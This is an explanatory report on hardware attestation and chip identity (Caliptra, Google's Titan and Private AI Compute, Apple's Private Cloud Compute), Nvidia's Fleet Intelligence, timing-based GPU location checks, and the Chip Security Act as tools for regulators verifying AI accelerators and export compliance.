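Caliptra, announced in 2022, moves the root of trust from the board into the accelerator. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed it as a block that designers can build into any CPU, GPU or accelerator. It has its own small processor, boot ROM and key vault, which holds keys that the firmware can use but not read.

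Caliptra builds up a chip's identity in four layers:

1. Hardware decrypts the chip's unique secret, which sits in fuses in encrypted form. The boot ROM derives a first identity key from it, and the maker certifies that key. Firmware updates don't change it.
2. The ROM mixes in "field entropy", random bits that the owner can burn into other fuses after delivery, and derives a second identity key.
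3. The ROM mixes in the hash of the first mutable code to derive a third key.
4. That code mixes in the hash of the main firmware to derive a fourth key, which signs attestation reports.

Each key certifies the next one. The last two layers work like DICE, so altered firmware gets different keys.

The second layer could protect a regulator from a maker that secretly kept copies of its chips' secrets, a possibility that nobody can rule out by testing an H100. An inspector could supervise as the field entropy is burned into a chip on its arrival at a data center, then certify the second identity. The maker couldn't calculate the new key from its copy of the original secret unless the chip leaked the added bits.

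The version counter is the 128-bit fused field described earlier, with the same fuse to turn the check off. The Open Compute Project publishes the specification. Version 2.0, from July 2025, maps the fuses and lists the registers that a JTAG debugger can reach. A regulator who wanted the same information about an H100 would have to ask Nvidia. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) describes the newer version as a complete security subsystem, whereas version 1.0 provided only identity and measurement.

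Caliptra's hardware design and firmware are open source (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*, 2025), so a government's experts can look for flaws in the boot ROM before anyone manufactures it. But they can't tell by reading the code whether a finished chip contains it. The chipmaker also designs the rest of the chip. If it left one controller unconnected to Caliptra, Caliptra could correctly report genuine firmware while that controller ran something else.

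Anyone can contribute to the project, but its four founders, all American companies, make up the technical committee. They decide major issues by a three-quarters vote, so any three can carry a decision. A Chinese treaty negotiator could read the code and propose changes, but would have no vote on them.

It is hard to establish which accelerators on sale in 2026 contain Caliptra. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* expected in 2022 that Microsoft and Google would require it in the computing, networking and storage chips they bought. Google Cloud describes it as a way to build trust in the firmware of CPUs, GPUs and TPUs, but doesn't tie it to a particular TPU generation. Axiado offers it as an option in a named product, but that product is a server-control chip, not an AI accelerator. Nvidia's membership in the Caliptra project doesn't show that its GPUs use the design, and the H100 went on sale about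 two years before the first specification was finished. A regulator should ask each maker which of its chip models contain Caliptra.

### When the maker is also the owner

Vertical integration makes some of a regulator's work much easier. If Google designs a TPU, installs it in its own building and eventually scraps it, no distributor can resell it to a smuggler. Google also has a registry entry for every Titan chip. In the earlier example of 600 GPUs that didn't respond, the regulator had to piece together their history from the owner, Nvidia and repair records. Google could look up the same history for its TPUs in its own systems.

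But the regulator would have to believe what Google found there. Premise 2, that a chip runs only firmware its maker has signed, doesn't restrict an owner who is also the maker. Suppose a regulator requires an operation counter in accelerator firmware, and an owner wants to hide a large training run from it:

| What the owner needs | H100s in an independent cloud company's data center | TPUs in Google's data center |
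|---|---|---|
| Firmware without the counter | Nvidia's signature, or an attack on each GPU | Google's signature |
| An approved hash for that firmware | An entry in Nvidia's reference list | An entry in Google's reference list |
| Chips missing from the inventory | A gap in Nvidia's sales records, or smuggled GPUs | A change to Google's registry |

The cloud company has to either break the hardware or get Nvidia to take part. Nvidia wants to please its customers, but it gains little from one customer's secret training run and could lose export licences over it. In the Google column, one company decides every step, and all the resulting signatures would be genuine.

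Google's internal controls include requiring several people to approve the use of the offline key that signs Titan firmware. But all the approvers could report to the same managers, which is also a weakness of double approval for debug unlocks.

Outside companies still handle some of the hardware. A contractor's plant provisions Google's Titan chips, so a regulator could compare the plant's output with Google's registry. This might expose chips missing from the registry, but it wouldn't reveal altered firmware.

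Google's accelerators are also becoming less of a closed system. TechSpot's *Google is spending billions to turn its TPU chips* reports that Google has decided to sell TPUs directly to customers, and describes a site in western New York whose developers plan to rent computing power from thousands of TPUs to the AI company Anthropic. By July 2026, Google had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it doesn't own (Dina, 2026, *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*). The cloud company Oracle plans to offer TPUs from 2027 (TechRadar's *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'*).

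If a company other than Google owned the TPUs, the regulator would be in much the same position as it is with Nvidia's GPUs. A second company could then contradict Google, but the regulator would no longer have the assurance that the chips never change hands. Physical attacks on the wiring around Titan would also matter more, because the owner would have unsupervised access to the board for years. Someone would also have to decide who checks the reports, because Google's existing systems verify a Titan when its machine joins Google's production network, and a customer's machine might never join it.

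### Published hashes and Google's gatekeeper

Google and Apple have built cloud services that process phone users' private requests, and both promise that the operator can't read the data. A regulator would want to know different things, but like these users, it would have to check a company that controls nearly everything the regulator could inspect.

In Google's Private AI Compute, the TPUs run the AI model and other servers pass requests to them. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, an outside review by the security company NCC Group, trace how a phone comes to trust this system:

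1. The phone contains a public key for the service. Google keeps the private key in an internal system called Keystore.
2. Keystore uses the private key only for a front-end server that presents a valid token.
3. Borg Prime, the system that schedules jobs across Google, issues the token after checking the server's attestation report.
4. The other servers, including those with TPUs, also get tokens from Borg Prime and use them to authenticate each other.

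The phone therefore relies on Borg Prime's check of the TPU servers. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue administrator, and that outsiders won't get the data unless "Google, as a whole organization, decides" to release it. Google could, for example, have Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server. They consider this dependence on Google unavoidable, because the TPU has to work on unencrypted data and Google builds it.

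Google publishes a hash of each server program before that program handles users' requests. If Google later published the program itself, anyone could check that it matched the hash. The hash commits Google to running that program but doesn't prove that the servers do run it. Attestation evidence would show whether they do, but outside experts couldn't yet inspect it when the service launched in November 2025. Google planned to allow this in a later release.

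### Public logs of approved software

Another weakness of a list of hashes on a website is that the company can edit it. A transparency log prevents unnoticed edits. The operator hashes every entry, then keeps pairing and hashing the results until one hash is left. Changing or deleting any entry changes that final hash, so anyone who saved the original will notice.

Checking a log doesn't require a copy of it. To show that one firmware release is in a log of a million entries, the operator supplies about 20 other hashes, because 2^20 is just over a million, or about 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A similarly short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

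The operator could still keep two logs and show inspectors only the one without violations. Regulators, researchers and customers therefore need to compare the final hashes they received to check that they were all shown the same log.

If a regulator accepted a TPU's report only when the TPU's firmware appeared in such a log, Google could still sign a special release without the operation counter. But it would have to either list that release publicly or leave the TPUs that ran it out of its reports, and the regulator could investigate the gap. The log wouldn't help, though, if Titan, which Google also makes, reported the wrong hash.

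### Outside audits

Auditors can examine what a hash doesn't reveal, such as source code and who has permission to change it. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute and found mostly low-risk problems, including one that could in rare conditions reveal who had sent a request.

The review's limits matter just as much to a regulator. Google commissioned it, and the consultants spent 21 days on the whole architecture, of which the TPU platform was one part. The scope excluded the AMD-based platform that runs the other servers. The consultants reviewed the rules that restrict administrators, but not how Google enforces them. They had no direct access to Google's internal tools, so they tested whether a crash would expose users' data by watching over a shared screen as Google crashed its own programs.

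An audit also goes out of date when the firmware changes. NCC Group reviewed Amazon's Nitro in early 2023, and Amazon can update the firmware on Nitro cards while the servers are running. A regulator would need either a new review for each important release or attestation that the running firmware is the version the auditors reviewed.

Phones connect to Google's service through relays that other companies run, so Google can't easily tell who sent a request. If a regulator sent test requests the same way, it could be harder for Google to direct them to specially prepared machines. This would work for a service that anyone can use, but not for a private training run.

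### Certificates from someone else

The most direct remedy for vertical integration is to give another company a role that the operator can't perform. Google already does this for some machines with Intel processors by letting customers have Intel's service check the attestation reports (Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*). NCC Group (2025) found that one such arrangement, which also stored the data with Amazon, removed the need to place "implicit trust in Google". That review didn't cover TPUs.

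Apple's Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's own chips in its own data centers. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of the work would move to Google's data centers and run on Nvidia GPUs. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, list the other parts of the Google-hosted system as Google's Titan chips, Intel processors and open-source host software.

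Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. It will publish every program for inspection, and its phones will trust only software that Apple has approved. At least two roots of trust from independent vendors must support the attestation for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. If Google altered Titan to report a false hash, the second root should still report the true one.

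Users still have to take several things on trust. Apple alone approves the software, and it also makes the phone that is supposed to reject any other software. Researchers can examine the published programs, but they will find a problem only if someone thinks to look for it. The ledger is accurate only if whoever adds a machine records it honestly. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer and provide more technical detail later in the year.

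Using two vendors protects less against a government than against a dishonest company, because Washington could send Google, Intel and Nvidia the same secret order. For mutual trust between states, *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes mechanisms that are fully open source, auditable and resistant to tampering even by states. A TPU used under a treaty could carry both Titan and a second root of trust from a supplier the other side chooses. Google would have to design the board so that neither root could be bypassed, and both sides would want to inspect it.

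Even then, the evidence would cover only the machines in the scheme. Apple's ledger can show which of Google's machines handle Apple's requests, but it doesn't list the TPUs that Google uses to train its own models. A regulator would need a ledger of every accelerator on the site, and inspectors who could search the building for unlisted ones.

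## Using GPU identity for export audits

Apple's ledger covers machines that serve one company's users, but an export regulator needs a similar list for GPUs that belong to many owners in many countries. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the companies are to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) audits them.

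Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, but the figure doesn't show how many are outside the United States. That total would be 2.5% of the four million GPUs in Baker and colleagues' cost estimate. The scope of the new requirement is also uncertain. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it applies to "some" overseas AI clouds. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain how an audit would verify location.

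### What the software reports

In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated optional software that could estimate a GPU's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. In May 2026, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available as a free service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. Most of it deals with ordinary problems such as overheating and idle machines.

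Nvidia's technical introduction and its user guides describe roughly this process:

1. The owner installs a program, the agent, on each server and enrols it with a token from Nvidia.
2. The agent collects readings such as temperature, power and utilization, and by default sends them to Nvidia every minute.
3. Once a day by default, the agent gets signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or fail.
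4. The owner sees the results on a dashboard and can download an inventory report.

Only step 3 relies on the GPU's keys. Nvidia's *Architecture* shows the other readings passing through the driver and monitoring software on the owner's server before they reach the agent, so a dishonest owner could change them. Nvidia also publishes the agent's source code, which lets customers check what the agent collects but also makes it easy to write a version that sends fake readings.

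The signed measurements are much harder to fake. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, the agent stores an address for obtaining a "nonce", a random number used only once. This suggests that Nvidia chooses the number, in which case an owner couldn't prepare a year's reports in advance.

But according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, Fleet Intelligence runs this attestation check only on Blackwell and newer GPUs that are not in confidential mode. An H100 can sign attestation reports, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't request them. For an H100 or H200, an auditor gets only what the owner's software reports. Blackwell GPUs can also lack attestation results for an innocent reason, such as a cloud company running them in confidential mode for customers.

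Evidence of a machine's location is weaker still. The dashboard groups machines by a "compute zone" that the owner types in when enrolling them, so a server in Shanghai can have the label "Malaysia". Nvidia's *Inventory* explains that the agent supplies the zone and that a machine without one appears as "Unassigned". The grouping is therefore not a sign that the software can detect where machines are, although Tom's Hardware took it as one.

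Nvidia may have another way to estimate location. It confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Infobae, which was relaying an article in MIT Technology Review. Fleet Intelligence could do this with the delay measurement from the December report, but Nvidia's technical introduction and user guides don't describe that method.

### Turning a delay into a distance

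Suppose BIS has a server in Singapore and wants to check a GPU that should be in Malaysia. The server starts a clock when it sends the GPU a random number to sign, and stops it when the signature arrives. The GPU's distance *d* from the server then has an upper limit:

*d* ≤ *v*(*T* − *p*)/2

Here *T* is the total time, *p* is the time the GPU spent signing, and *v* is the speed of the signal. Dividing by 2 accounts for the signal travelling both ways.

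If the round trip takes 12 milliseconds after subtracting the signing time, the signal had 6 milliseconds to reach the GPU. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in ordinary glass fibre, so the GPU is within about 1,200 km. In a vacuum, light travels about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,800 km. A cautious regulator would use the larger limit, because an owner might install a microwave link or hollow fibre, which carry signals at nearly vacuum speed.

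Mainland China and the island of Hainan are both more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so this reply would rule them out. Shanghai is about 3,800 km away, so a GPU there would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply, and about 38 over ordinary fibre even if the cable ran in a straight line.

An owner can make a GPU seem farther away by delaying its reply. Indirect cable routes and busy routers also add delay. But the owner can't make the GPU seem nearer, because the GPU can't sign a random number before receiving it and no signal travels faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the GPU is close. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy, so the regulator can repeat the test 100 times and use the fastest reply.

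The regulator's server has to time the delay, because the owner could edit a measurement made and reported by the agent. Timing is also better evidence of location than an internet address, which an owner can disguise by routing traffic through another country. Fleet Intelligence has a setting for sending its reports through such an intermediary, because many companies use one for ordinary security reasons.

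Signing time makes it harder to limit how far away the GPU could be. Suppose a GPU normally takes 50 milliseconds to sign and the whole exchange takes 62. If the regulator subtracted nothing, the limit would be 9,300 km, which is too large to be useful. If it subtracted 50 milliseconds but the owner had made the GPU sign in 45, the GPU could be 2,550 km away, far enough to reach Hainan, when the regulator thought it was within 1,800. The regulator should therefore subtract only the shortest time in which that model of GPU could sign.

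A better design would keep the signature out of the timed part. The GPU could prepare secret answers in advance, reply to each timed question with a quick lookup, and sign a record of the exchange afterwards. The GPU would have to store the answers where the host couldn't read them, which would probably require new firmware.

Some borders are also too close for timing to help. Hanoi is about 140 km from China. A regulator with a server in Hanoi could show that a GPU there was on the Vietnamese side only if the round trip took less than one millisecond, after subtracting a signing time that might be much longer and might vary. Servers in several cities could narrow the area, but each would be subject to the same measurement error.

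### Servers that moved from Malaysia to Shanghai

A recent case shows the kind of diversion an audit would have to detect. According to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia.

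Suppose the Malaysian customer had enrolled the servers in Fleet Intelligence before they moved, and that the new owner wanted them to seem to be in Malaysia still:

| What the owner does | Daily identity check and zone label | Timed challenge from Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the label "Malaysia" | Passes | Reply is too slow |
| Sends the traffic through a computer in Malaysia | Passes | Reply is too slow |
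| Has another GPU in Malaysia reply | Fails if the auditor checks which GPU signed | Fails if the auditor checks which GPU signed |
| Copies the GPU's key to a laptop in Malaysia | Passes | Passes |
| Turns off the agent | No result | No result |

The timed challenge catches relaying, because the computer in Malaysia has to forward the random number to Shanghai and wait for the signature. But if the computer has a stolen key, it can sign immediately and pass. The timing check therefore depends on premise 1, that nobody can copy a chip's identity.

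Turning off the agent is much easier than stealing a key. Nvidia's *Configuration* lists a setting that disables attestation, and a single command removes a server from the service. These features are reasonable in a monitoring tool that a customer chose to install, but in an export audit, the auditor couldn't tell a missing GPU from one whose owner changed a setting. The auditor would have to compare the enrolled GPUs with Nvidia's sales records and ask about every gap.

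Auditors also shouldn't rely on results supplied by the owner, who can download the inventory report as a spreadsheet and could edit it before handing it over. BIS should get the results directly from Nvidia or, better, get the signed reports and check them itself. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported before the November announcement that Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software, so getting the results from Nvidia might require changing the service.

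### What makes an owner comply

An owner who no longer has a GPU can't sign with its key unless whoever has it cooperates. A timed challenge limits how far away the GPU can be, because its reply can't travel faster than light. The hardware contributes nothing else, so a GPU whose owner never installs the agent still runs at full speed, whether it is in Malaysia or Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that the software only monitors GPUs, so Nvidia couldn't use it to switch off any it found in China.

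A contract obliges companies to install the agent, leave attestation on and keep the GPUs in the permitted country. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the new requirement or what happens to companies that break it.

Nvidia's main leverage is probably the supply of new GPUs. Before the November announcement, it had reportedly begun requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol before they could become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips. Losing access for cheating would badly hurt a growing cloud company that expects to buy the next generation, but would matter very little to a company set up to make one large purchase and resell it. The reseller's customer in China never signed a contract with Nvidia.

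The threat of losing supply also works only if honest companies can still buy GPUs. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that new US rules in November led Nvidia to stop shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The threat is much weaker if a Malaysian company can't get new GPUs even when it reports every one it has. Nvidia could restore the incentive to report by resuming sales first to companies with complete records.

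Inspections cover some of what reporting misses. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, and missing reports could help it choose which sites to visit. An inspector can also send a GPU a challenge from inside the building. If a dummy box in the rack forwarded the challenge to Shanghai, the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds longer. That delay is much easier to detect than a difference of one or two milliseconds, so timing may work better as an aid to inspectors than as a replacement for them.

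Even a perfect record of locations wouldn't show who was using the GPUs. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet without moving any. Separate Commerce Department rules on remote access, in force since 19 November, deal with this.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require something similar by law. Representatives Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Republican, are co-sponsors of the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The bill would make the Commerce Department require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for tracking location or monitoring inventory, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

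The Act leaves the choice of mechanism fairly open. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits". The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, which applies "to the maximum extent practicable" with techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. Under this wording, the department could demand timed challenges, accept Fleet Intelligence as it is, or settle for a scheduled visit.

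Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections aren't necessarily random. This is a good objection because an owner who knew the date could borrow back GPUs it had illegally lent out. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, concluded in September that having chips report their location would be the cheapest option.

By 4 December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Senate's version already contained it. Eastland reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to include it in the final bill. The negotiators had reportedly made minimal changes to the Act, but Congress hadn't yet released the bill's final text or voted on it. Congress has passed a defence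 bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances look good. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them.

### Is location tracking feasible?

The Act's sponsors argued in 2025 that the necessary technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could certainly do it, though they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

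The two sides may partly be talking about different things. Fleet Intelligence shows that Nvidia can check the identity of Blackwell GPUs every day in working data centers, so that part is now hard to call unworkable. The association has a stronger case on location. Nvidia has demonstrated a delay-based location estimate, but its user guides give no accuracy figures, and a method that works for customers who want to find their own machines may fail when an owner is trying to falsify the result. BIS could settle much of this with a trial in which one team moved GPUs between countries and another tried to locate them.

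### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia has objected more strongly to controls that could disable a chip. In August 2025, it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It argued that hackers could use such features too. Fleet Intelligence is consistent with that statement, because the customer installs it knowingly and it can't turn anything off. But the new requirement makes installation less voluntary, since a neocloud that refuses may lose access to Nvidia's products.

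China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States backdoor access to secure systems, and Nvidia denies that they could. Chinese experts can read the agent's source code and confirm that it only collects data. They can't check the GPU's closed firmware this way, so Nvidia's denial is far more convincing for the agent than for the chip.

Even without a backdoor, the agent could reveal when a foreign laboratory starts a large training run, because by default it sends an American company a minute-by-minute record of how hard each GPU is working. An export audit doesn't need this record, and owners can already exclude it from what the agent sends. A rule that required only a signature and its timing would be easier for foreign governments to accept.

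Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act, which would not let anyone disable a diverted GPU. He plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would verify its licence before connecting. The GPU would then enforce the rule, so a smuggler's customer could no longer evade it by leaving the agent off.

Nvidia has said its chips should not have this kind of control. It would also make China's question harder to dismiss, because whoever issued the licences could stop a foreign data center by refusing to renew them. It would do little about GPUs already in China, whose owners have no reason to install a licence check.
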